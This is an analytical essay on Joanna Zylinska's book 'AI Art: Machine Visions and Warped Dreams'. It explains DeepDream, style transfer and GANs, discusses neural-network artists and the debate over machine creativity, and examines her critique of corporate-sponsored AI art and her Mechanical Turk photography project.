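# Joanna Zylinska's "AI Art: Machine Visions and Warped Dreams" (2020)

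## Neural-network art and the origins of the book, 2015 to 2020

Joanna Zylinska's *AI Art: Machine Visions and Warped Dreams* (2020) is a short book about art made with or about artificial intelligence. Zylinska argues that "Can computers be creative?" is the wrong question to ask about such art, and that much of the art serves the companies that supply and fund the technology. Many of the works she discusses come from the few years before publication, when artists had begun using neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training on examples.

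Zylinska is a media philosopher who also makes and curates art. When the book came out, she was professor of new media and communications at Goldsmiths, University of London, according to the author's note in her announcement, *New book*. She is now professor of media philosophy and critical digital practice at King's College London.

In 2017 the Ars Electronica festival in Linz, Austria, chose artificial intelligence as its theme and invited Zylinska to speak at its symposium. In her acknowledgements, Zylinska calls the event the book's "original inspiration – and provocation". A conference in Moscow and a prize jury for post-photography in London, both in spring 2018, helped her settle the book's argument. She also credits the workers of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for short, badly paid digital tasks, with turning the book in a more critical direction.

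The book has twelve short chapters between an introduction and a conclusion, and Zylinska compares their arrangement to a funnel. The opening chapters deal with intelligence, ethics and the climate crisis. The middle ones narrow to machine creativity, robot art, particular works made with neural networks and a photographic project of her own. The book then widens again to the future of art. Open Humanities Press published it in a series that Zylinska edits, for books somewhere between a long essay and a monograph. The text is free online under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA 4.0), which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it if they credit the source and release their version on the same or similar terms. Some of the pictures may have other conditions.

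### Humanism and post-humanism

Much of the argument depends on what Zylinska means by humanism, which is the view of the human as a self-contained, unique subject who stands above nature and technology. On this view, a painter has an idea, and the brush and pigment merely carry it out. In chapter 2 she objects to humanism partly on political grounds, because people present the values of particular cultures as universal and hide the exercise of power that made them seem so.

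Post-humanism, the position Zylinska defends, holds that humans have always developed together with tools, other organisms and their surroundings. Her examples start with flint. Despite its prefix, post-humanism is mainly a claim about the past and doesn't depend on a forecast that people will one day merge with computers. Zylinska counts the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of such a merger among the "hubristic narratives" that AI research has revived. In Chapter 4, she extends post-humanism to art, arguing that every artwork since the cave paintings came from human artists working together with nonhuman things, including drugs, viruses, fungal networks and the internet.

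The workings of a neural network cannot settle a claim that broad, but they do show which parts of a picture came from the artist's choices and which from the training photographs. The book covers these workings rather briefly. The techniques from this period that matter for the book are DeepDream, style transfer and the generative adversarial network. Text-to-image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which make a picture from a written description, have since displaced them in general use.

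### DeepDream

DeepDream began as a way to inspect image classifiers, networks that assign labels to photographs. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) tried to find out what each layer of such a network responds to. A typical network of the time had 10 to 30 layers. The early layers responded to edges and corners, the middle ones to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees.

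The procedure takes a trained classifier and leaves its connection strengths alone throughout. The user passes a picture through it and picks a layer. The program then computes, for every pixel, how much a small change to that pixel would raise or lower the layer's activation, that is, the strength of its response. It shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, passes the altered picture through the network again, and repeats. As a formula:

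$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{g}{\mathrm{std}(g)+10^{-8}}, \qquad g=\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the picture as a list of pixel values, and $S(x)$ is the mean activation of the chosen layer. The gradient $g$ lists the effect of each pixel on that activation, and $\eta$ is the step size. Dividing by the standard deviation of $g$ keeps the steps about equally large whichever layer the user picks, and the tiny added number prevents division by zero. This version of the rule comes from *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes*, a programming notebook by the artist Gene Kogan, where the simplest routine repeats it 20 times by default. Ordinary training instead holds the pictures fixed and alters the connection strengths.

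The rule gives dull results on its own, so Kogan's notebook first applies it to a small version of the picture, then enlarges the result by a factor of 1.4 and applies it again. This makes features appear at several sizes. The notebook also reduces fine-grained noise.

The choice of target also matters. *Feature Visualization* lists several possible targets, among them a single unit, a channel (all the units that detect one feature, wherever it occurs in the picture) and a whole layer, as in DeepDream. When the target is a whole layer, nobody chooses a feature in advance, and the program strengthens whatever the layer already detects. If a cloud looks faintly like a bird, the first pass makes it a little more birdlike. The layer then responds more strongly to the bird on the next pass, and after enough passes a detailed bird appears in the sky.

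Dogs and other animals turn up so often because Mordvintsev and colleagues had trained their network mostly on pictures of animals. The features it could strengthen were therefore largely animal features. The eyes presumably have the same cause, since photographs of animals are full of them. Two other results in the post support this explanation. A network trained on photographs of places turned random noise into architecture, and a network made to produce dumbbells drew them with a muscular arm attached, probably because it had never received a picture of a dumbbell without one. The choice of layer also matters. In *Deepdream prototypes*, Kogan (2015) found some of the less common forms, such as chalice-like bowls, by enhancing different layers.

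The post named the technique "Inceptionism" after the design of the network, Inception. Google then released the code. According to Google Research's *DeepDream*, users could choose the picture, the layers, the number of repetitions and how far to zoom in. They could also use a different trained network.

### Style transfer

*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) appeared two months after the Google post and showed a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront redrawn in the styles of Turner, van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. Like DeepDream, the method uses a trained classifier and changes only the pixels, but it reduces a total error with two parts instead of increasing a score.

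The content loss measures how far the new picture departs from the photograph in what it depicts. The program compares the responses of one fairly high layer to both:

$$L_{\text{content}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\left(F_{ij}-P_{ij}\right)^2$$

$F_{ij}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $j$ to the new picture, and $P_{ij}$ is its response to the photograph. A filter is a group of units that detect one feature across the picture. High layers retain the objects and their arrangement but lose the exact pixel values, so the scene can be repainted with different pixels.

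Style needs a measure that ignores where things are. For each pair of filters, Gatys and colleagues multiply the two responses at every position and add up the products:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Suppose one filter responds with 1, 0 and 2 at three positions, and another with 3, 0 and 1. Multiplying the two responses at each position and adding the products gives a sum of 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. The sum stays the same if the positions are shuffled, as long as both filters' responses move together. These sums therefore capture which features occur together, such as a certain blue with a certain curl of the brush, but not the composition. The style loss adds up the squared differences between the new picture's sums and the painting's over five layers, to cover both fine and coarse texture.

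The program starts from random noise and reduces a weighted total:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\alpha L_{\text{content}}+\beta L_{\text{style}}$$

The user chooses how heavily to weight content and style. A heavy weight on style produces a textured version of the painting with hardly any of the photograph left, while a heavy weight on content keeps the riverfront clearly visible but makes the painter's style harder to see. Gatys and colleagues concede that content and style cannot be completely separated, and usually no image matches both perfectly. Their published images used a ratio of content weight $\alpha$ to style weight $\beta$ of one to a thousand or one to ten thousand. The two losses have different numerical scales, so these ratios do not mean that style mattered a thousand or ten thousand times more.

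"Style" in this method means the texture statistics of one painting. Zylinska uses "style transfer" more loosely, for any AI imitation of established artists. Her main example, *The Next Rembrandt* (2016), was based on an analysis of more than 300 scans of Rembrandt's works and shows a new sitter, so it is not style transfer in the sense used by Gatys and colleagues.

### Generative adversarial networks

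DeepDream and style transfer both rework pixels with the help of a classifier that someone trained for another purpose. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to turn random numbers into pictures. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method, which trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ and turns it into a picture $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a picture $x$ and returns a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture came from the training data. Both networks work on one objective, in opposite directions:

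$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln D(x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\ln\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real pictures in the first term and over random inputs in the second. Training the discriminator raises the total by moving its scores for real pictures towards 1 and for fakes towards 0. Training the generator lowers the second term by making its fakes score higher.

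In practice one can flip the sign and give the discriminator a loss to minimise, which *Generative Models* (2026) describes as a standard classification loss. If the discriminator gives a real picture 0.9 and a fake 0.2, its loss is $-\ln 0.9-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. This is low because the discriminator tells the two apart well. To train the generator, the program then works backwards through the discriminator to find which changes to the generator's connection strengths would have raised the fake's score, and makes them. If the next fake scores 0.4 and the real picture still scores 0.9, the discriminator's loss rises to about 0.62. The discriminator then trains again, and the two continue to alternate.

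As the fakes improve, both scores drift towards 0.5 and the loss approaches $-\ln 0.5-\ln 0.5$, about 1.39. This is the lowest loss the discriminator can achieve once real and fake pictures are indistinguishable. Scoring everything 0.6 would raise its loss to 1.43. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, given networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is always at its best, the game has its optimum where the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data. The objective there is $-\ln 4$, which is the 1.39 with its sign reversed. A useless discriminator would also return 0.5 for everything, so the score alone does not show that the pictures are good.

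Training is more delicate in practice. Early on, the fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the generator learns little because raising a fake's score from 0.01 to 0.02 changes $\ln(1-D)$ by only 0.01. The same improvement changes $\ln D$ by 0.69, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the generator maximise $\ln D$ instead. They also warn that a generator trained too long against an unchanging discriminator may turn many different random inputs into the same picture, a problem practitioners call mode collapse.

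Zylinska gets some of this wrong in Chapter 7, where she writes that one network generates "convincing and correct input" while the other has the task of "controlling and improving upon this input". The generator takes random noise as input and produces pictures as output. The discriminator scores these pictures rather than improving them, and only the generator's connection strengths change in response. The training photographs go only to the discriminator, so the generator learns about faces through the corrections that follow from the scores.

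### How four artists made their works

In *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, Tyka (2016) names Gene Kogan and Memo Akten among the artists who responded to the release of the DeepDream code. Kogan's video *Neural Synthesis* is based directly on DeepDream, although Zylinska's wording makes DeepDream sound like an advanced version of Kogan's technique. The video runs for two minutes and 41 seconds, and Kogan says in *neural synth* that he made it for the creativity exhibition at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference.

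Kogan strengthens several individual channels at once instead of a whole layer. He assigns each to its own region of the frame with a mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that lets a channel's changes through in some places and blocks them in others. According to the statement on AI Art Online's *Gene Kogan*, each frame starts from the previous one, and he distorts the canvas as he goes. *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes* shows the simplest case, which is to trim about 5 per cent from the edges of a finished frame, stretch it back to full size and run the procedure again. Repeated many times, this looks like an endless zoom. Kogan used Google's trained network, so his own decisions were about the channels, masks and motion.

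Mike Tyka worked at Google and co-wrote the Inceptionism post with two others. For *Portraits of Imaginary People*, which he showed at the 2017 festival in Linz, he turned to GANs, which he trained on roughly 20,000 high-resolution portraits from Flickr, according to Engadget's *Artistic AI paints portraits of people who aren't really there* (2017). His main difficulty was image size, because most generative models of the day produced images smaller than 256 by 256 pixels, which look poor in print.

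In *Superresolution with semantic guide*, Tyka (2017) explains how he got round the limit. A first GAN makes a face of 128 by 128 pixels. A separate program then locates the facial features and marks them in colour on a guide image. Tyka shrinks the face and guide to 96 by 96 and cuts them into overlapping tiles. A second network enlarges each tile eightfold, and he blends the results into a portrait of 768 by 768. The guide gives the second network context that a small tile lacks, since a patch of skin looks much the same on a cheek as on a forehead and the network has to generate the right texture for it. The second network is trained so that its output matches the small face when shrunk again, but the fine detail only has to look real.

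Much of the work was manual. Tyka found that a smaller, cleaner set of photographs worked better than a large one with blurred or partly hidden faces, and he wrote a phone app to sort pictures by swiping. He also sorted the networks' output. In *Work in progress*, Tyka (2017) complains of mode collapse and of patches where smooth skin turns hairy, and calls the faces he posted "highly cherry-picked". For some portraits he added a third stage that reached about 4,000 pixels a side. He had no training photographs of that size, so the network could not have learned what pores or eyelashes look like. The detail at that scale is an artefact, though he preferred it to a plain enlargement.

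This account of Akten and Klingemann relies on chapter 7 of the book, which gives less detail about method. Zylinska describes Akten's *Learning to See: Hello, World!* as starting with a network that has not yet received any data. A surveillance camera supplies images of whoever stands in front of the computer, and the network picks out patterns in them as they arrive. Viewers see shifting, somewhat painterly faces. Zylinska adds that the network supposedly "forgets" when it receives too much information. This could happen simply because training on new images changes the same connection strengths that hold traces of earlier ones.

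Mario Klingemann also showed work in Linz in 2017, and has been artist-in-residence at Google Arts & Culture, the company's online platform for museum collections. He adapts open-source code and trains on large public collections such as those of the British Library and the Internet Archive. For his face works, he trains one network to turn markers for the positions of the eyes, mouth and other features into a face, and another to derive markers from a face. The generated faces look more photographic when the training material is photographs, and more like art when it is engravings or paintings. He then feeds each network's output, including noise, into the other and joins the results into videos in which one face melts into the next, sometimes with an eye or a lip slightly out of place. Klingemann has said that he wants algorithms capable of "almost autonomous creative behaviour", though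 he still decides which results are interesting enough to keep.

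## Why the book calls "Can computers be creative?" the wrong question

Artists who built picture-making machines disagreed about this question long before they had neural networks. Harold Cohen launched his painting program AARON in 1973 and wrote the rules it followed. He refused to call it creative, as Audry and Ippolito report in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art without Artists?* (2019), because it only carried out his instructions. *Playing By the Rules* (2018) connects this view with Ada Lovelace, who objected in 1843 that Charles Babbage's proposed computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Cohen thought a later program of his might be creative because it could modify itself. But this ability also came from rules, so if Lovelace's objection holds for AARON, it holds for the later program too.

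Leonel Moura came to the opposite conclusion about his own machines. His small wheeled robots draw coloured lines across a large sheet. Each one senses its surroundings and follows a few simple rules, and Moura doesn't design the picture in advance. He argues that the robots have "at least some degree of creativity" because they produce novelty. He compares the rules to a novelist's schooling, which doesn't make the teacher the author of the novel.

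This is a fair answer to Lovelace, since a person can write every rule and still not foresee the result. But it doesn't yet show that the robots are creative, because unforeseen results can also come from luck. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, quote an example from the philosopher Berys Gaut, in which someone walking through a studio accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill into a beautiful and original picture.

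Zylinska discusses Moura's work as part of *Artistes & Robots*, a 2018 exhibition at the Grand Palais in Paris with works dating back to the 1950s. It included Nicolas Schöffer's moving sculpture *CYSP 1* (1956), a 1959 painting machine by Jean Tinguely, and a robotic arm by Patrick Tresset that sketched a still life with a Bic pen while responding to visitors' movements. Jérôme Neutres, one of the curators, said that artists build such machines to make works they could not make alone. According to Zylinska, visitors cared less about the drawings than about watching a machine draw clumsily. A definition of creativity based only on the finished picture would leave out what they enjoyed.

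### Boden's definition and du Sautoy's use of it

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are "new, surprising and valuable", and she distinguished three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing conceptual space, the set of rules and habits that defines what is possible in a field. An example would be a fresh portrait in an established style. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before, as the first non-Euclidean geometry did for mathematics.

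Zylinska discusses Boden's ideas through the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, whose book *The Creativity Code* (2019) focuses mainly on transformational creativity. Du Sautoy thinks people spend much of their time repeating the same routines. A machine's unexpected suggestion might interrupt those routines, he argues, and so computers could help humans "to behave less like machines".

Du Sautoy also calls the idea of creativity as novelty with value a "very twentieth-century capitalist take on the word", and traces it to the self-help books that the advertising executive Alex Osborn wrote in the 1940s. This suits Zylinska, who wants readers to stop treating creativity as a neutral measure. But a definition that comes from advertising can still be useful, and du Sautoy himself goes on using this one when he asks whether a computer has gone beyond what its programmer had in mind.

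### The Next Rembrandt

*The Next Rembrandt*, a project led by Microsoft with several partners, shows what we can and cannot decide with these criteria. A deep-learning algorithm extracted the most characteristic features from scans of Rembrandt's works. Together they described a white man with facial hair, wearing dark clothes, a white collar and a hat, against a dark background. The team turned the data into a new image and 3D-printed it with ink that simulated oil paint, giving the surface the texture and depth of brushwork. They unveiled it in Amsterdam in 2016.

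The picture meets Boden's criteria of novelty and value, since Rembrandt never painted this man and many people valued the result. It is weakest on surprise, because the team aimed for a typical Rembrandt and people were surprised only that a computer had produced it. At most, the picture shows a cautious kind of exploratory creativity.

Zylinska is harsher and calls such work mimicry. She contrasts it with mimesis, Aristotle's word for the way art imitates nature. As she reads Aristotle, an artist who imitates nature also adds to it, so mimesis is creative even without the later ideas of originality and genius. Mimicry only repeats, and she describes it as "a belaboured resemblance which is also a masquerade".

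The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the algorithm produced a face that appears in none of the scans. A better distinction is that Rembrandt was responding to a sitter in front of him, whereas the program worked only from his paintings. Zylinska's more serious complaint is that this kind of work ignores art's power to create new ways of saying something different about the world or intervening in it. She writes that it reduces creativity to "the repetition of the same". She is objecting to a lack of novelty and value, so she is judging the picture by something close to Boden's criteria.

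The project also led *New Scientist* to suggest that if a computer can break down a great artist's style so easily, great artists may be more machine-like than people want to believe. Zylinska develops this idea in her own argument.

### The argument in steps

The argument is mainly in chapters 4 to 6, with some support in chapter 9. It relies on the philosopher Vilém Flusser's idea of the apparatus, which is a machine together with its program and infrastructure. An apparatus determines what its user can do. Flusser's main example is the camera, whereas a hammer or a paintbrush is a simple tool, not an apparatus.

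1. People who use an apparatus choose among the options its program allows. A photographer has intentions, but the camera's program shapes those intentions in turn. Flusser calls this "programmed freedom".
2. Humans also run on programs. DNA sets out a sequence of possibilities for each body, and culture supplies instructions of its own, which is why strangers' wedding photographs look so alike.
3. Artists have always worked together with nonhuman things.
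4. "Can computers be creative?" treats the computer as an imperfect copy of a self-contained human who decides and acts independently of technology. No such human has ever existed.
5. The question is therefore a poor one, and it would be better to ask in what way humans can be creative.

Zylinska denies that this makes people automatons. She says they still act and remain responsible for what they do. The first three steps are plausible if a "program" is anything that limits a range of possibilities, but the word then covers very different things. Engineers designed the camera's settings, nobody designed DNA, and a couple can refuse to pose for the usual wedding photographs. Humans and computers can both have programs in this broad sense and still differ in almost everything relevant to creativity.

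The fourth step is the weak one, because asking whether computers can be creative doesn't require believing in a solitary genius. Some people who ask no doubt have one in mind, and the argument works against them. But Boden defines creativity in terms of an ability and its products, with no condition about where the ability came from. Even if a composer owes her music to her genes, her piano and her teachers, listeners can still ask whether her second symphony is more original than her first.

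In chapter 5, Zylinska compares the creativity of two machines. She finds that AARON has "a rather narrow scope of creative possibilities" and that Moura has taken things "much further, visually and conceptually". These are judgements of degree about systems that combine people and machines, and they make sense only if such systems can be more or less creative.

### Philosophers who keep the question

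In *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026), Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that creativity takes different forms and isn't all-or-nothing. They distinguish between what an observer can judge from the output alone and what depends on the process, the person and the surrounding society. By the first standard, they count agents built on language models as creative in Boden's combinational and exploratory senses. One of their examples is GPT-5.2, which derived a new formula in theoretical physics by finding a pattern in simpler expressions.

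They deny these agents transformational creativity, partly because a model of human language can only draw on what it has learned from humans. Zylinska's second step is a good reply, since human painters also learn from existing paintings, and some of them still started new styles. Her argument therefore removes one bad reason for answering no, but it leaves open whether computers can be creative.

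Zylinska is drawn to the philosopher A. N. Whitehead's account of creativity as change that comes about as organisms act on their environments. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) has a similar starting point. It defines a machine as creative "to the extent that" it takes part in a continuing process through which new structures, meanings or actions become possible in a meaningful environment. This definition does not refer to a self-contained subject, human or otherwise, yet it allows one machine to be more creative than another. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that asking whether computers can be creative depends on an outdated picture of the human.

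Pearson and colleagues give Zylinska more support. Many philosophers require conscious intention for creativity, which would rule out today's computers. Pearson and colleagues drop this requirement. They argue that creativity depends on whether the maker has an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and in a way that isn't random. Gaut's paint-spiller lacks this ability. A stated intention is good evidence of the ability, but other evidence can include a record of repeated success, an adaptable response to obstacles, or the knowledge that someone designed the system for the purpose.

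Moura's robots do fairly well on this test because they can keep making different pictures by the same non-random process. *The Next Rembrandt* does worse because it became known for a single portrait, and Pearson and colleagues say they would not call a machine creative if it made one painting and then broke down. The project's design counts somewhat in its favor, although its designers were aiming at likeness to Rembrandt's work.

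Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. They cite GANs as systems that evaluate and refine their own outputs to fit a prompt, but a GAN does its scoring and correcting only during training. They also cite the growing use of the phrase "creative AI" in books and newspapers, though they admit that a count of the phrase includes sentences denying that creative AI exists.

*Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Thomson-Jones, 2026) raises the most direct objection to Zylinska. Thomson-Jones agrees that following rules doesn't prevent creativity, because some traditional art is both rule-bound and creative. But she holds that such art is creative only when an agent makes it, and that the rules of generative AI model some of the functions of agency without producing an agent. If she is right, humans would still differ from generative AI in the way that matters,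 by being agents, even if Zylinska proved that they run on programs from birth to death.

Whether Zylinska is right depends on what creativity requires of a maker. Gaut uses "flair" for a cluster of capacities that he thinks creativity requires. Helliwell's *Can AI create with flair* concludes that AI can achieve flair, provided that flair requires skill but not understanding. These philosophers' disagreements about intention, agency and understanding don't depend on whether humans have ever lived without tools.

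### "Mindless" images and "uniquely human" reflection

Treating humans and machines as alike also creates a problem within the book. In chapter 7, as part of her wider case against the AI art of the time, Zylinska complains of "the mindless generation of images" with neural networks. If a painter also executes programs, Zylinska needs another reason to call the network's pictures mindless but not the painter's.

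The best reply the book allows is that "mindless" describes how people use an apparatus. In Chapter 10, Zylinska asks who makes a picture, in what circumstances, for what purpose and what is sacrificed for it. In the conclusion, she asks people to reflect critically on their stories and dreams "while widely awake". By this standard, a painter who paints the same sunset every week because it sells is working mindlessly, and an artist who uses a GAN to make a considered point is not. The reply fits the first three steps of the argument well, because people can all work within some program and still differ in how much they think about what the work is for.

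In chapter 9, Zylinska accepts that both humans and nonhumans will see and act in future, but she says that reflection on what is good, and on competing claims about it, "will be uniquely human". This is hard to reconcile with her insistence in chapter 10 that her defence of art for humans has little to do with "any residual humanism".

Zylinska's argument is defensible under her own definition of humanism, because a species can have a unique ability without being self-contained or superior. No other animal has a trunk like an elephant's, for example. Reflection might likewise be unique to humans even if it grew out of speech, writing and other technologies.

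However, the reply above reintroduces the exception by using reflection to separate worthwhile art from mindless variation. If only humans can reflect, then computers working alone cannot make the art Zylinska cares about. In that case her answer to "Can computers be creative?" is no, and she can't also hold that the question was misguided.

Zylinska offers no argument that reflection is uniquely human, and other chapters make the claim harder to defend. In chapter 8 she suggests that what people experience as ethical decisions might be primarily bodily reactions run by an "algorithm" of DNA, hormones and other chemicals. Reflection on the good would then have much less influence than the reply requires. In chapter 2 she warns that an AI's intelligence could take a form that humans fail to recognise. They might also fail to recognise when an AI is reflecting.

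Zylinska could drop the word "uniquely" without much loss to her argument. Her critical standard depends only on the claim that people must judge what art is for because they have to live with the results, which would hold even if a machine could reflect too. She comes close to saying this in Chapter 10. There she also comes closest to giving the answer her introduction promises, writing that robots and algorithms "surely can" replace artists, poets and professors, at least in producing things that people find beautiful or will buy. She thinks it is more important to ask how to preserve the conditions, including public galleries and art schools, in which creativity still matters for humans. This practical question about money and institutions would be just as pressing if computers turned out to be creative.

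## The book's case that AI art serves its makers and sponsors

Zylinska's harshest judgement of the art itself is also about money and institutions. In chapter 7 she writes that much AI art, to put it unkindly, is "a glorified version of Candy Crush", the mobile game in which players line up coloured sweets to clear one screen after another, each much like the last. She means that the art keeps people pleasantly occupied while technology companies benefit.

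Zylinska begins her argument with funding, writing that Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple support and sponsor much of the artistic research on AI. These companies are the main players in what she calls platform capitalism, an economy dominated by companies that own the digital services through which others work, trade and communicate. She points to Tyka's job at Google and Klingemann's residency there. She also cites the catalogue of the 2017 Ars Electronica festival, in which the director, Gerfried Stocker, wrote that investors had never before put so much capital into promising innovations. To Zylinska this sounded like publicity for Silicon Valley investors.

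Zylinska thinks the works offer endless variation inside a closed system, with each new face or pattern unpredictable but sure to resemble the last. Viewers are mildly entertained and don't ask whose faces went into the data or who profits from them. The art therefore becomes "a PR campaign for corporate interests", and arts organisations go along with it because they hope AI will bring funding and excitement.

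Zylinska draws on three theorists to explain why this matters. She takes from the artist Hito Steyerl the questions viewers should ask, such as which faces appear on which screens, and who counts as "signal" and who as "noise". She borrows the term "neurototalitarianism" from the philosopher Franco Berardi to describe a condition in which images and messages reach people so fast that they panic and can no longer reason about events. She also uses the philosopher Byung-Chul Han's concept of "psychopolitics", the idea that companies now control people through pleasures such as likes and personalised feeds, so that people willingly exploit themselves.

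Zylinska asks whether it would be "a step too far" to say that AI art can serve neurototalitarianism, and on her evidence it would be. She says that neural-network art pacifies its viewers, but she has no audience study and relies on her own reaction to a few works she has chosen. She also reports that artists and the public soon got bored with DeepDream, which suggests that they weren't very captivated, although she points out that bored people may go on clicking.

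The evidence about sponsors is uneven too. Zylinska calls Tyka, Klingemann, Gene Kogan and Memo Akten "poster boys for AI art as underwritten by Google", but she names no job, grant or commission that Kogan or Akten received from the company. Kogan used a trained network that Google had released, but it was available to anyone.

Even where a company did pay, its involvement doesn't determine what a work does, and the book contains two good counterexamples. One is *Shapeshifting AI*, which the feminist collective voidLab showed at the same 2017 festival. Zylinska praises it for questioning who "us" refers to in talk about AI. The other is *Waterfall of Meaning*, made by a Google research group, which she saw at the Barbican Centre in London in 2019. Visitors typed a word and watched it drift towards other words that people tend to associate with it. When Zylinska typed "intelligence", it swerved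 towards "he". A Google project had shown her a bias in the data, which she says art of this kind fails to do.

Her case is stronger when she looks closely at the pictures. She notices that although Klingemann draws on large public collections, his morphing faces still tend to look like "pretty white young girls". This observation begins to answer Steyerl's question about which faces appear, and it would be a fair criticism no matter who had paid for the work.

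### Trevor Paglen and Lauren McCarthy

Zylinska prefers artists who make people think about how machines see, and for whom. Her main example is Trevor Paglen, who had earlier photographed classified military bases and satellites. His *It Began as a Military Experiment* (2017) looks like rows of ordinary colour portraits until a visitor gets close enough to see small white marks on the faces. The photographs come from FERET, a database of thousands of pictures, many of them of workers at a military base in Maryland. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had them collected to help develop and train facial recognition systems. Paglen spent months choosing portraits, retouched them and ran them through an algorithm that marks key points on a face. A visitor who reads the accompanying material learns whose faces they are and why the military wanted the pictures.

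For *Sight Machine* (2017), Paglen staged a concert by the Kronos Quartet in a San Francisco warehouse. Cameras filmed the musicians, and a screen behind them showed how several computer-vision systems analysed the footage, using coloured outlines, circles and squares. Sometimes he turned a camera on the audience, whose faces became rectangles. He wanted to find out what such systems see. Zylinska thinks the work fails to show this but does expose a gap in translation. The software processes numbers, and the shapes on the screen translated its results for human eyes, so the audience still didn't see as the machine does.

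An audience could easily miss this point, and Zylinska accepts that people need the story around Paglen's pictures to understand them. For *From 'Apple' to 'Anomaly'* (2019–2020), he covered a curved wall at the Barbican with about 30,000 photographs from ImageNet, a database that researchers use to train computers to recognise objects. According to the wall text, the work would expose the bias in such databases. Zylinska found that it failed to do this and overloaded the senses, but she credits it with alerting visitors to a change in how vision works.

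Zylinska objects to much the same sensory overload in the work of the neural-network artists, and she describes both *Sight Machine* and the art she compares to Candy Crush as "squiggles". Her preference for Paglen must therefore depend on the ideas surrounding his work, and she has no more evidence about his audiences than about Klingemann's. She also doubts that exposing surveillance changes much, since people already know that Amazon and Google watch them and very few leave. If she is right, it is unclear how much the companies gain from art that exposes nothing.

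Lauren McCarthy's *LAUREN*, which Zylinska discusses in chapter 11, needs less explanation because its volunteers can notice what is strange about it without reading any theory. McCarthy installs cameras, microphones, switches, door locks and taps in volunteers' homes. She then watches the volunteers constantly and does what a smart speaker would do, such as turning on the lights, and also advises them on whether they need a haircut. She calls this becoming "a human version of Amazon Alexa". People already accept roughly the same service from a device, but Zylinska observes that the loss of privacy starts to feel strange once a person is doing the spying.

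Zylinska also credits *LAUREN* with an implicit response to the climate crisis, because even a small convenience such as a voice-operated switch depends on minerals, labour and data from around the world. That argument comes from the researchers Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler, and nothing she describes in the volunteers' homes suggests it.

### Zylinska's *View from the Window*

Zylinska made a work of this critical kind herself, using Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Clients, called requesters, post tasks at a fixed price, and eligible workers can accept them. The service is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Amazon has called it "artificial artificial intelligence" because people do jobs that would be too expensive to program a computer to do.

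For *View from the Window* (2018), Zylinska hired 100 MTurk workers to each take one photograph from a window of the room they were in. She asked them to make it beautiful by their own standards and ruled out stock photos and old pictures. She presented the photographs in pairs. The title refers to Nicéphore Niépce's *View from the Window at Le Gras* (1826 or 1827), traditionally considered the first photograph. Zylinska wanted to make a group portrait of a workforce that its clients know only by number.

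Zylinska says she paid double the US living wage. The film excerpts printed in the book include the line "Total HIT value: $35", where HIT is Amazon's term for a "human intelligence task". She doesn't say whether this total covers all 100 photographs, but the arithmetic suggests it does. She expected the task to take one to two minutes, so 35 cents a photograph would come to between $10.50 and $21 an hour. At a minute and a half, the rate would be $14 an hour, close to double the federal minimum wage of $7.25, which may be what she means by a living wage.

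For comparison, Zylinska quotes an article in *The Atlantic* about research on MTurk pay. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used a browser plugin to record 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers. They found that the median wage was about $2 an hour and that only 4 per cent of the workers earned more than $7.25 an hour.

The $2 figure isn't directly comparable with her rate, because it includes unpaid time spent searching for tasks or working on tasks that workers give up. Without this time, Hara and colleagues put the median at $3.18, so Zylinska paid roughly three to seven times as much for the work itself. Her rate was still not unusual among requesters, who paid $11.58 an hour on average, although half paid less than $4.57. Workers earn so little partly because a small group of low-paying requesters posts a huge number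 of tasks.

Her rejection rate was much further from the norm. Zylinska rejected 20 per cent of the first submissions, because some workers had sent stock photos and some download links didn't work, and she reopened the task until she had 100 pictures. In the pay study, requesters had rejected only 0.6 per cent of the tasks whose outcome was known, though workers may have kept that figure low by abandoning tasks they expected to fail. Workers aren't paid for rejected tasks, and those with a poor approval record can be excluded from other tasks or even from the platform. The workers whose links failed may have done the job properly, unlike those who ignored the instructions and sent stock photos. Zylinska gives the 20 per cent in an endnote and doesn't discuss how the rejections affected the workers.

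Zylinska is more open about the project's relation to Amazon. In chapter 9 she admits that using MTurk could perpetuate unfair working conditions by validating the platform, and she repeats this in *Talking to Joanna Zylinska* (2023), an interview with José Vertedor. She defends the project by saying it was meant to explore those conditions. That is reasonable, but if an artist can criticise a platform while paying to use it, then using Google's tools doesn't by itself make an artist a publicist for Google.

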